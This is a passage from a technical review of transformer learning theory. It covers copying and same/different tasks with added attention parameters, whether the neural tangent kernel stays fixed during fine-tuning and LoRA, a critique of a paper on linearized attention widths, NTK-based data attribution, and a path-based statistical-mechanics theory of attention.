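The first change adds aXXᵀ to the attention scores, where XXᵀ is the table of inner products between the positions' embeddings. Since embeddings of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, this gives a bonus to pairs of positions that hold the same token, whatever the token is. With ordinary random weights, equal tokens get no such bonus on average, which is why N was so close to singular in the same/different task.

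Suppose the bonus is 5 and all other scores are zero. The third position then divides its attention almost equally between itself and the first position in ABA, and between itself and the second position in ABB. If the values carry information about position, the output distinguishes the two templates for any choice of tokens.

However, the change would not have this effect in the one-layer network of the regression theorem, because the output comes from the special end token, which never equals an ordinary token. A network would need one layer to compare the ordinary tokens and another to bring the result to the end token, so the theory of N motivates the change but does not prove that it works.

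The second change adds b times the attention-weighted average of the input embeddings to a head's output. With tied embeddings, this raises the score of every token in proportion to the attention it receives. In the copying task, the derivative of F(x, j) with respect to b is close to one if j = x and close to zero otherwise. Training on A, B and C therefore increases b, which raises the score for answering D with D by the same amount as the score for answering A with A.

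Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the test loss then falls from the start for a suitable choice of learning rates. In their proof, they train only the parameters b, in which case the training and test losses initially fall at the same rate. Like the negative result, this result covers only the first instant of training. Unlike a skip connection, the added term can bring in a token from any position the head attends to.

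### Experiments on templates and Wikipedia text

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the changes on two tasks with short programs. The first task used the earlier templates for programs that print 1 or −1, and the transformers had two layers and 128-dimensional embeddings. In the second, the variables held strings and the network had to answer with the right string. These transformers had four layers and 512-dimensional embeddings. The test programs differed from the training programs only in using names that never occurred in training.

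Standard transformers improved on the new names as the training set grew, but they needed a lot of data to learn such simple programs. The modified transformers needed roughly a tenth as much on several template tasks. In one of these tasks, networks with both changes had to decide whether the first token of a string makes up the majority of the rest. On the copying task, standard transformers got worse as the embedding dimension grew, in line with the theorem, and adding b fixed this.

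For each run, Boix-Adserà and colleagues reported results from the best of 1,000 passes through the data, which they chose using a validation set that also consisted of unseen tokens. The results could therefore hide a later loss of the ability to copy, which Lazić and colleagues observed in two of their four networks with copying heads and ordinary trainable embeddings.

The changes also helped on ordinary text. GPT-2 has 117 million parameters and 144 heads, so two numbers per head add only 288 parameters. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained both versions from random weights for 20 passes through two collections of Wikipedia articles:

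| Data set | GPT-2 perplexity | With a and b |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 64.00 | 60.46 |
| WikiText-103 | 16.83 | 16.40 |

Perplexity fell by 5.5% and 2.6%, which is a lot for so few parameters. But the paper does not report how much results vary between runs, and it does not test a and b separately on this task. Wikipedia text also rarely requires a model to copy a token it has never seen, so the gain may come from easier copying of familiar tokens or from faster training.

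### Diagonals in pretrained models

Pretraining may produce something similar to a and b without any change to the architecture. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to distinguish αβα from αββ, the pretrained model did better than a randomly initialized one. In some pretrained heads, the weight products had unusually strong diagonals, as if a multiple of the identity had been added. The researchers suggest that these diagonals might explain why the pretrained model needs less data.

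*Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) had already described such diagonals, mainly in image models. The pattern was less clear in GPT-2, where the query–key product often had a negative diagonal and the value–output product often had a positive one. The positive value–output diagonals are consistent with copying through b. Negative query–key diagonals mean that a head attends less to repeated tokens, but this too makes its output depend on which tokens are equal.

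Initialising a model with strong diagonals gives little of the benefit of pretraining. Trockman and Kolter lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 28.87 to 28.21 this way, but their value–output diagonal was negative, and copying needs a positive one. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports at best a marginal improvement from the same kind of initialisation in a 400-million-parameter model. Removing the diagonals from a pretrained GPT-2 and fine-tuning it again would test the explanation better.

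### Copying and renaming in trained language models

Large language models can apply abstract rules and copy the answer. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of random tokens, then an incomplete third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time.

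They traced this ability to three groups of heads. In the early-layer heads, the last token of each example attends to the earlier position that holds the same token, and the head passes on that position instead of the token's identity. Heads in middle layers use these positions to predict which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the token with that role. The early heads do what the parameter a makes easier, and the later heads do what b makes easier, although the model has neither parameter. But the random tokens came from the model's vocabulary, so nearly all of them must have occurred in training.

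Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch on a similar task. They measured how often swapping the internal representation of a token's role made the model follow the opposite rule. This rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. It was also high in transformers with identical query, key and value matrices, and even in MLPs. These results support the view that varied data matters, and suggest that special attention parameters are unnecessary when the tokens are familiar. They do not contradict the copying theorem, because the hardest test used training tokens in new roles rather than unseen tokens.

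Tokens that a model has hardly seen match the theorem more closely. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many language models for such tokens and prompted the models to repeat them. The models typically gave between 0.1% and 1% of their vocabulary a probability below 1% in every prompt. Land and Bartolo's explanation, which agrees with the gradient calculation, is that each training step pushes the output vectors of all absent tokens away from the model's average output, so the model learns to give them very low scores.

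Newer models still have trouble repeating some tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to repeat every token in their vocabularies. The models failed on between 7% and 10% of the tokens, including 16,884 of the 248,320 in Qwen3.8-27B. Lack of training probably explains only some of these failures, since the test required an exact match of every byte. In a separate test, five models copied text containing problem tokens with 39.5% accuracy, which rose to 65.7% when Tang and colleagues spelled the same text with tokens the model handled well. The models could therefore often copy the text itself, but had difficulty with particular tokens.

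Tests that rename variables in code give mixed results. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that models rely on informative names, but does not identify the mechanism. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), renaming variables raised five models' accuracy at predicting a program's output by 1.8 to 11.0 points, while unrolling loops lowered it by 17.2 to 43.5 points. These tests measure equivariance or invariance with ordinary names, so accuracy could drop because of learned associations with the names even if the model copies perfectly.

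A new variable name also rarely requires a new token, because the tokeniser can spell it with several familiar ones. The model must then copy a sequence, which can fail in other ways. Lazić and colleagues trained networks on symbols up to a fixed number of tokens long and tested them on new symbols. The networks did well at the lengths they had seen but worse on symbols one token longer. Those trained on symbols of at most two or three tokens tended to leave off the end of longer ones.

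## Measurements of whether the kernel stays fixed during training

The theorems in the last three sections cover either networks that train only their last layer or the first instant of full training. They do not show whether a transformer's kernel stays fixed while all its weights change, so researchers have to measure this. The best evidence for a nearly fixed kernel comes from fine-tuning pretrained models.

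### A test for fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues studied RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words. They put classification tasks into the same format. To classify a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The gradients of these scores define the empirical NTK. Each score has its own gradient, so with C label words and N training examples, the Gram matrix has CN rows. The kernel predictor starts from the pretrained model's scores, since these already contain information about the task.

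The experiments covered 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random samples of each size. To classify a task as showing kernel behaviour, they made three checks:

- Kernel regression must reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- For linearization, the linear model f_lin, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, must achieve at least half the improvement that fine-tuning brings.
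- For fixed features, the average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning must be below 2.

The first check is necessary but not sufficient, because a kernel can solve a task even if fine-tuning solves it differently. Linearization and fixed features are the two parts of the definition. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and urged readers to look at the underlying numbers. The last threshold is so lenient that a kernel can change a great deal and still count as nearly fixed, since an entry that triples has changed by twice its original value.

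### Results on fourteen tasks

Kernel regression came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of them consistently showed kernel behaviour. The table gives the percent accuracy of SGD fine-tuning and of regression with the initial kernel, and then the average relative change in the kernel's entries.

| Task | Examples per class | Fine-tuning | Kernel | Change in kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
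| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 16 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 0.39 |
| | 64 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.66 |
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | 16 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 0.14 |
| | 64 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 0.37 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 16 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 3.52 |
| | 64 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 1.74 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 16 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 0.58 |
| | 64 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 0.75 |
| TREC (type of question) | 16 | 80.3 | 56.0 | 2.87 |
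| | 64 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 9.63 |

Fine-tuning still outperformed the kernel with more data. With 512 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 97.2% on TREC and 83.9% on SNLI, while the kernel reached 88.2% and 74.6%. On SST-2, fine-tuning reached 92.0% and the kernel reached 91.0%.

The average change in the kernel's entries poorly predicts whether kernel regression works. With 64 examples per class, the SNLI kernel changed about as much as the SST-2 kernel, yet regression fell almost twelve points short of fine-tuning on SNLI and only half a point short on SST-2. The linearization check separates the two tasks better. After fine-tuning with Adam on 64 examples per class, the linear model recovered about 93% of the improvement on SST-2 and 26% on SNLI.

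On AG News with 16 examples, the kernel changed a lot, at least in some samples (the standard deviation was 4.44), although regression worked well. Fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour on this task either. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the task could be solved in the kernel regime with a very small learning rate, but that the best results came with a larger rate and more complicated training.

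Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee similar predictions. On SST-2 with 16 examples, the two methods misclassify 11.0% and 11.7% of the reviews, so they could disagree on up to 22.7% of them. The linear model also does well on this task, which strengthens the evidence for kernel behaviour.

### Why a task close to pretraining needs only small updates

Malladi and colleagues explain these results using the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, which they call χ. For squared error, χ is the error rᵢ from the first section. For cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Every gradient step is proportional to χ, so training makes only small updates to a model that already does the task well, and the model's gradients hardly change over such a short distance.

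They call a task natural if χ tends to zero on every example as the pretrained model becomes infinitely wide. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task has both properties of kernel behaviour, provided that the network's outputs stay bounded and fine-tuning can change them. Unlike the limits at initialisation, this result applies to pretrained starting weights.

In this limit, however, the model has already solved the task before fine-tuning starts. The theorem describes a correction that shrinks to zero, so the formal definition divides by the largest χ to make the comparison meaningful. The theorem gives no bound on how small χ must be for a finite model.

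A preliminary check by Malladi and colleagues gives little support to the assumption. The average χ was lower in RoBERTa-large (width 1,024) than in RoBERTa-base (width 768) on four of nine tasks, higher on three and the same on two. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

The assumption also cannot explain every success, since the kernel can apparently be useful even when the pretrained model does little better than chance. On RTE, another task about whether one sentence implies another, the pretrained model scored 53.1%, while kernel regression and fine-tuning with 16 examples per class both reached 60.0%.

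### How much depends on the prompt

The usual alternative to a prompt is a new output layer for the classes. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, using the new layer instead of a prompt lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 79.7% for fine-tuning and from 88.3% to 62.3% for kernel regression. Malladi and colleagues had first trained the new layer with the rest of the model frozen, to give the kernel a reasonable starting point.

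The prompt's wording also affects kernel regression more than it affects fine-tuning. With "It was" left out and the blank placed right after the review, fine-tuning still reached 88.1% on SST-2, but the kernel dropped to 78.3%. So fine-tuning can adapt to an unnatural prompt by changing the features, whereas kernel regression has to use the features the prompt produces at the start.

Malladi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the failures. The TREC prompt only puts a blank and a colon before the question, which barely indicates that the missing word should be a type of question. On SNLI, the label word "Maybe" connects the two sentences ungrammatically. The TREC results fit this account. With 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 81.9% without the prompt, using a new output layer, and 77.8% with it. The entailment tasks are harder to explain, because the pretrained model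 starts well above chance on SNLI, where the kernel does badly, and near chance on RTE, where it does well.

### A sign-based kernel for Adam

The NTK describes SGD, while most transformers train with Adam. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Early in training with a small learning rate, the gradients change little between steps, so this division leaves approximately their signs. If every weight moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss, the output on x changes by

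f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ) ≈ −η sign(rᵢ) ∇f(x; θ)·sign(∇f(xᵢ; θ))

where the sign function applies to each coordinate separately. The size of the error no longer matters, only its sign. The last factor takes the place of the NTK, but it is not symmetric. Suppose the gradients on x and y are (3, −1) and (1, 2). The NTK is 3 − 2 = 1. The sign-based similarity is 2 if the training step is on y and the test is on x, but −1 if their roles are reversed.

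Malladi and colleagues prove that this asymmetric function describes sign-based training in the kernel regime. They also tried a symmetric version, sign(∇f(x))·sign(∇f(y)), which is a true kernel and easier to use in regression. The two versions performed similarly on most tasks, but on TREC with 16 examples per class the asymmetric version scored 22.7%, against 58.1% for the symmetric one and 79.6% for Adam. They suspect the low score comes from the unusual method needed to solve regression with an asymmetric function.

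Fine-tuning with signs alone did about as well as Adam, which supports the approximation for short training runs. SGD also came within four points of Adam when the model had a prompt. But Malladi and colleagues cite work by Littwin and Yang showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning can preserve the kernel

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models with limited computing resources. It freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A has r rows. In the version that Malladi and colleagues analyse, B starts with random entries and A starts at zero, so the correction starts at zero.

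Let G(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG(x), and the gradient with respect to B is zero at the start. The matrix therefore contributes

⟨BᵀG(x), BᵀG(y)⟩ = tr(G(x)ᵀBBᵀG(y))

to the NTK. If the entries of B have variance 1/r, the average of BBᵀ is the identity, and the average contribution is ⟨G(x), G(y)⟩, as in full fine-tuning. LoRA thus applies a random projection to the gradients. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection approximately preserves the inner products between N examples if r is large enough compared with log N.

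The following estimate of the approximation error at small r is not from the paper. If G(x) has rank one, its contribution to K(x, x) has a relative standard deviation of √(2/r), which is 50% for r = 8. A transformer has many weight matrices with independent projections, so their errors partly cancel. With 24 matrices that contribute equally, the relative standard deviation of K(x, x) falls to about 10%. In the paper's experiments, LoRA with r = 8 performed similarly to full fine-tuning on several tasks, and the two kernels also performed similarly to each other.

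This argument explains LoRA's success only if full fine-tuning is already in the kernel regime. On a task such as TREC, where the initial kernel performs poorly, preserving that kernel would not help.

### Larger generative models

Tests on generative models are harder because the output is a distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 training positions, a full Gram matrix would have 50 million rows. Recent studies of large models therefore rely on indirect measurements or theory.

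*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the NTK of a large language model changes during fine-tuning, but mainly in size, while its direction stays stable. A change in size alone matters little for the fixed-kernel approximation because, with squared loss and very small steps, multiplying the whole kernel by a positive number makes the network follow the same path at a different speed.

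Stability of direction is harder to interpret because the largest eigenvalues can dominate the measurement. Suppose direction means the cosine similarity between kernel matrices. If a kernel's eigenvalues change from 10 and 0.1 to 10 and 1 while its eigenvectors stay the same, the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is still 0.996, but the network now learns the second component ten times as fast. If a task depends on such components, the initial kernel could be misleading despite the high cosine similarity.

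*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) presents a method that fine-tunes a model through only some token positions, often 100 to 500 in generative models, and usually matches fine-tuning through all of them. The paper assumes the kernel regime for models including LLaMA-3-8B. To justify this assumption, it reports that the mean weight drift in LLaMA-3-8B stays below 0.011 in every group of parameters.

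Small changes in the weights do not imply a fixed kernel, because they can still change a layer's features substantially. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs of size 1 and random weights of size 1/64 has outputs with a typical size of 1. If each weight changes by 1.1% of its size, with the same sign as its input, the output changes by 4,096 × 0.011/64 ≈ 0.70. Kowsher and Chen call their analysis a predictive design model rather than an exact description of training, and the success of their method does not rule out changing features.

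Other work makes the kernel regime a choice instead of assuming it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights θ₀. For squared error and a constant penalty of strength λ, they bound this distance after training time t by

|θ_t − θ₀| ≤ 2L|r₀|(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where r₀ lists the initial errors and L bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. With it, the distance can never exceed 2L|r₀|/λ. This should keep the gradients close to their starting values if they vary smoothly.

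Their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation is weaker, because it keeps growing with training time even when λ is large. A strong penalty also limits how much the model can learn, and performance was worse at the highest setting. Where the linear approximation was good, the spectrum of the initial NTK correlated strongly with LoRA's performance. This correlation could help in choosing which layers to train.

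*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) extends NTK theory to pretrained starting weights. It proves a convergence guarantee for fine-tuning attention with early stopping, with a rate that depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay, and reports supporting experiments on modern language models. The guarantee does not by itself establish how far a particular model's kernel moves.

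None of this work settles whether fine-tuning large generative models is usually lazy. A convincing test would measure the kernel before and after fine-tuning one model on one task, and compare the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of the linear model. It would also need to vary the learning rate and training length, since both affect how far the kernel moves.

### The claim about linearised attention

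Small updates are plausible in fine-tuning because the model is already pretrained, an advantage that training from random weights lacks. Malladi and colleagues note that features do change when large models are pretrained in practice. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* makes the much stronger claim that even a simplified attention layer would have to be impractically wide to reach the kernel regime.

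The paper represents n training images as the rows of a matrix X, each scaled to unit length. The simplified layer replaces X with XXᵀX, which is attention with identity query, key and value matrices and the raw scores as weights. A network with one hidden layer of m units and the ReLU activation, max(0, u), then classifies the results.

If G = XXᵀ is the table of inner products between the original images, the corresponding table after the layer is

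(XXᵀX)(XXᵀX)ᵀ = G³

The layer therefore cubes each eigenvalue of G, and with them G's condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. The paper argues that the finite network's initial NTK is close to its infinite-width limit only if the width m is at least of order κ⁶n log n. The measured κ is about 1,200 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, which gives widths above 10²⁴ and 10²⁹.

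### Why the theorem does not establish a necessary width

The cubing is correct, but the conclusion about width does not follow. The proof uses a concentration inequality to show that, with high probability, the difference between the finite and infinite kernels is at most of order

λ₁³√(n log n/m)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G. Making this expression small guarantees a small error. The resulting width is therefore sufficient, if the rest of the proof is right. To show that it is necessary, one would need a lower bound on the error for narrower networks, and the proof does not contain one.

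The same reasoning would also rule out convergence for the ordinary ReLU network that the paper uses for comparison. For that network, the theorem gives a width of order n log n, which is about 660,000 for the 60,000 MNIST images, ignoring constants. Elsewhere the paper gives κ²n log n, or about 10¹². Both are far larger than the largest width in the experiments, 4,096, yet the paper describes this network as converging. An appendix on influence scores also estimates that a width of about 1,600 is enough for the attention network.

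The proof has a second gap. It compares the error with the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, which it bounds from below using the smallest eigenvalue of G³. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, at least 59,216 eigenvalues of G³ are zero, so this bound is zero. The proof instead uses the smallest positive eigenvalue of G³, which the inequality does not justify. The smallest eigenvalues of the kernel and G³ can be very different. For example, with the inputs 1 and −1, G has an eigenvalue of zero, but no ReLU unit responds to both inputs, so the NTK is a multiple of the identity and has no small eigenvalue.

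Even a correct lower bound on the initial error would leave open how much the kernel changes during training, because the theorem covers only the kernel at the start. A finite network could begin with a kernel that is far from the infinite-width formula but barely changes during training. The rescaling argument of Chizat and colleagues in the first section shows how this can happen without large width.

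### A layer that mixes training examples

The rows of X are different training images, not the tokens of one input, so the layer compares each image with the rest of the training set. The product can be grouped as X(XᵀX), so the layer multiplies every image by the same fixed matrix XᵀX. The architecture is therefore an ordinary ReLU network applied to linearly transformed images.

A real attention layer cannot be reduced this way because its attention weights depend on the input sequence. If X held the tokens of one sequence, XXᵀX would be a cubic function of that sequence. Each training example would have its own X, so the table of inner products between training examples would no longer be G³. The paper extends its result to layers with query, key and value matrices, but the rows of X are still training examples.

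The softmax experiments have the same limitation. All images have unit length, and the layer divides their inner products by √d, where d is now the number of pixels. For MNIST, no score can exceed 1/28, so the attention weights are almost uniform and the layer maps every image to nearly the same average. The paper correctly warns that the agreement with the kernel is therefore meaningless. This happens because of the choice of inputs and scaling, and need not happen in trained attention between tokens.

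### What normalisation does to the cubed matrix

In the experiments, the paper also scales each row of XXᵀX back to unit length before the ReLU network. If D is the diagonal matrix of the row lengths, the table of inner products becomes

D⁻¹G³D⁻¹

The matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its largest eigenvalue is at most n, whereas λ₁³ could be as large as n³. The bound on the kernel error should therefore no longer contain the factor λ₁³. Each entry of the initial NTK is now an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, and its standard deviation is at most 0.5/√m. At m = 4,096 that is below 0.008, while the diagonal entries of the limiting kernel are 0.5. Errors across many entries can add up, so some small eigenvalues may still be inaccurate, but errors of this size do not indicate a failure to converge.

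Normalisation need not remove the large condition number. If the row lengths are similar, D is close to a multiple of the identity and the ratio of eigenvalues hardly changes. The paper assumes similar row lengths by requiring different images to be nearly orthogonal, with inner products of at most μ/√d for a moderate constant μ. But on MNIST it reports an average cosine similarity of 0.318 for the plain network's features, which would require a μ of about 9. The stated correction to the condition number is of order μ², so it is not small.

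The paper justifies assuming near-orthogonality by considering data that vary equally in all directions. For 60,000 such examples in 784 dimensions, standard random-matrix theory gives a condition number of about 1.6, compared with the 1,200 measured for MNIST. The MNIST images, which make κ⁶ enormous, are therefore very unlike the data for which the assumption is natural.

### The infinite-width kernel and the measured distances

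The paper also derives an infinite-width NTK for its attention network and proves that the mean squared error of each entry is at most C/m. In a separate measurement, the cosine distance between the finite-width and infinite-width kernels falls as width increases. The kernel therefore converges, and "non-convergence" can only mean that the error is still too large at practical widths. The paper attributes the remaining error to the cubed eigenvalues, which the cosine distance cannot measure. But the infinite-width kernel uses the same transformed inputs, so it has the same amplification.

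The main experiment compares the outputs of trained networks with those of the infinite-width predictor:

| Data | Network | m = 16 | m = 1,024 | m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain ReLU | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| | With XXᵀX | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain ReLU | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| | With XXᵀX | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The distance between the plain network and its kernel predictor falls as width grows. For the network with XXᵀX, the distance rises with width on CIFAR-10 and moves up and down on MNIST over the full range of widths. Yet at every width shown for CIFAR-10, the network with XXᵀX is closer to its kernel predictor than the plain network is. These are absolute distances, so they also depend on the size of the outputs.

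These results also do not isolate changes in the kernel. The networks trained for 500 epochs with Adam, and the appendix lists cross-entropy as the loss for ten classes, whereas the kernel predictor comes from ridge regression. Under ordinary gradient descent, individual weights move less in a wider network, but this is not necessarily true under Adam, because its steps for each weight are roughly the same size at any width. A large condition number can also prevent a network from fitting some components in 500 epochs, even if its kernel never changes. The plain network trained under the same conditions, so these differences do not fully explain the contrast, but attributing it to feature learning would require measuring the NTK before and after training.

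The results show that a fixed linear transformation of the inputs can greatly change how closely a network's outputs match an infinite-width prediction. A formula that works for plain images at a given width may therefore not work equally well after preprocessing. The results do not establish that transformers are outside the kernel regime at every practical width.

### Data attribution with a fixed kernel

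Data-attribution methods estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. A fixed kernel makes this easy because one can calculate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. Let α = (K + λI)⁻¹y be the coefficients of ridge regression. Without example i, the prediction becomes

f₋ᵢ(x) = f(x) − αᵢ [(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)]ᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

In the first section's example, the training strings were AA with label +1 and AB with label −1, and the prediction for BB was −0.5. This formula gives −0.33 with AA removed and 0 with AB removed. If the correct label for BB is +1, removing either string reduces the error, so both strings count as harmful.

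*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the empirical NTK to calculate Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over training subsets of every size. Fine-tuning would require a separate run for each subset, but the paper's method, FreeShap, computes the full Gram matrix once and uses the relevant part for each subset. In the paper's experiments, the signs of Shapley values were more stable than those of leave-one-out scores when the other training examples changed.

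FreeShap relies on the finding of Malladi and colleagues that kernel regression can resemble fine-tuning with a prompt. This is a reasonable starting point on SST-2, but on SNLI or TREC the kernel is a noticeably worse classifier than the fine-tuned model, so its scores may explain predictions that the fine-tuned model does not make. Stable signs in the scores would not rule this out, because a method can consistently give the wrong explanation.

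*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* also tested whether small changes to training images can alter the influence attributed to them. It took the 10% of training images with the highest influence scores, changed each pixel by at most 0.03 in an adversarial direction, and counted how often the sign of an image's influence flipped. With projected gradient descent, a standard method that finds such changes in many small steps, the flip rate on ten-class MNIST was 3.3% for the plain network and 28.9% with XXᵀX. The rates were 3.1% and 19.1% on CIFAR-10, and 15.5% and 14.0% on a two-class task of separating cars from planes.

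These rates do not measure how much the kernel moved, because the paper calculates influence with a ridge-regression formula based on the finite network's empirical NTK, and the signs could flip even if that kernel stayed constant throughout training. High flip rates are also not specific to this form of attention, since adversarial training raised the plain network's rate on MNIST to 43.4%, about the same as the attention network's 42.2%. The rates do show that small changes to training images can reverse influence scores, which is a problem for anyone who uses such scores to remove harmful data.

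The paper extends its warning to TRAK, DataInf and EK-FAC, three attribution methods for large models, and recommends caution whenever κ exceeds 100. This cutoff depends on the unsupported width requirement. Some attribution methods also don't need the kernel to stay fixed throughout training. TRAK, for example, linearises the model around its trained weights, which can be accurate near those weights even if the kernel changed a lot earlier in training. The paper's advice to compare scores from several checkpoints is still sensible, but a more direct check is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and see whether its predictions change as the scores implied.

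## Theories in which training changes the kernel

Assuming a fixed kernel makes training easy to analyse, but it leaves out much of what attention layers learn. A theory can still use kernels if it has equations for how they change. One group of researchers has calculated the kernel a network ends up with, and another has followed it step by step through training. More recent work uses the symmetry between tokens to show that training can reach only a small set of weights.

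### A kernel built from attention paths

The usual infinite-width limit keeps the number of training examples n fixed while the width m grows. In *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024), Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues let both grow while n/m stays constant.

The network has an input matrix, L attention layers with H heads each, and a linear readout. It has no MLPs or skip connections, and every layer computes its attention weights from the original input instead of the previous layer's output. The theory describes training the input, value and readout weights while the query and key weights stay frozen at given values, which can come from an earlier training run.

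An attention path is a choice of one head in each layer, so there are H^L paths. Two layers of four heads have 16. Each path π turns the input x into a vector ξ_π(x) by averaging the tokens with the attention weights of its heads, one layer after another. The output is proportional to

Σ_π w_π·V₀ξ_π(x)

where V₀ is the input matrix and w_π is the scaled product of the readout and the value matrices along the path.

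Tiberi and colleagues study a Bayesian version of training, which draws weights at random but favours small weights that fit the labels. The mean prediction is again that of kernel ridge regression, with the noise variance λ as the penalty. The kernel is

K(x, y) = H^(−L) Σ_π Σ_π′ U_ππ′ C_ππ′(x, y),  C_ππ′(x, y) = ξ_π(x)·ξ_π′(y)/D

where D is the number of entries in an input token. C_ππ′ compares the output of path π on x with the output of path π′ on y. Its weight U_ππ′ is the average of w_π·w_π′/m over the trained networks. A path with large weights therefore has a large diagonal entry in U, and an off-diagonal entry shows that training has correlated the weights of two paths.

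The matrix U minimises

R(U) + (1/m)[log det(K + λI) + yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y]

The function R does not depend on the data and is smallest when U is the identity matrix. The bracket is small when the labels are likely under a Gaussian with covariance K + λI, so it favours kernels that suit the task. It grows in proportion to n, so its influence depends on n/m. As n/m tends to zero, only R matters, and the kernel becomes

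K(x, y) = H^(−L) Σ_π C_ππ(x, y)

This is the fixed kernel of the infinite-width limit for the given query and key weights. It weights every path equally and includes no comparisons between different paths.

With a single head, U is a single number, so training can only rescale the kernel. At λ = 0, rescaling does not change the mean prediction, because the scale cancels. The kernel can adapt usefully to the task only if the network has several paths.

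### Path weights in experiments, and pruning

Tiberi and colleagues first tested the theory on sequences of 30 noisy observations of a hidden state that switches back and forth. They trained the network on 100 sequences to tell whether the probability of a switch was 0.3 or 0.7. The network had two layers of two heads each, which gives four paths. The researchers designed the query and key weights of one head in each layer by hand and gave the other heads random ones. The path through the two designed heads reached about 94% accuracy by itself, while each of the other three paths performed at chance.

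At width 10, U suppressed two of these three paths and gave the third a strong negative correlation with the good path. At width 1,000, U was close to the identity. The network then used all four paths equally and did worse than the good path alone.

A simplified example shows why a negative correlation can help. Suppose the good path extracts s + ε, a signal plus noise, and the other path extracts only the noise ε. With weights of 1 on the diagonal of U and −1 off it, the kernel between two inputs is proportional to

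(s + ε)(s′ + ε′) − (s + ε)ε′ − ε(s′ + ε′) + εε′ = ss′

The noise cancels. Ridge regression with the fixed kernel could also subtract the noise, but it would have to learn to do so from the examples. In the experiment, comparing different paths had a clearer benefit when the data were noisier.

In the second test, each prompt contained two labelled images from different classes and a third image to match with one of them. Tiberi and colleagues trained a network with two layers of four heads by gradient descent on 528,000 prompts of handwritten characters from the Omniglot data set. They then froze the query and key weights and applied the theory to 600 prompts. The adapted kernel was more accurate than the fixed one on both new Omniglot characters and pictures of clothing. They chose the best λ for each width, so the comparison does not depend on one arbitrary noise level. In both tasks, direct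 sampling of trained weights agreed well with the theory even at width 10, although the theory is exact only in the infinite limit.

When Tiberi and colleagues calculated the path weights U from the network trained by ordinary gradient descent, the block structure and the signs of the entries resembled those in the theory. They then scored each head by summing the absolute values of U over all pairs of paths through that head. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads, which held 25% of the parameters, barely lowered accuracy on Omniglot and slightly raised it on the clothing pictures, without retraining. They achieved a similar reduction in a network with eight heads per layer. But these networks are tiny, and ranking eight heads is much easier than ranking the thousands in a large language model.

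The theory leaves out how queries and keys learn, and in the image experiment gradient descent had already trained them. It also leaves out parts of a production model, including MLPs, skip connections and attention that depends on the previous layer's output. The Bayesian calculation describes which weights fit the data, but not which of them a particular optimiser will reach.

### Scaling the output and the scores

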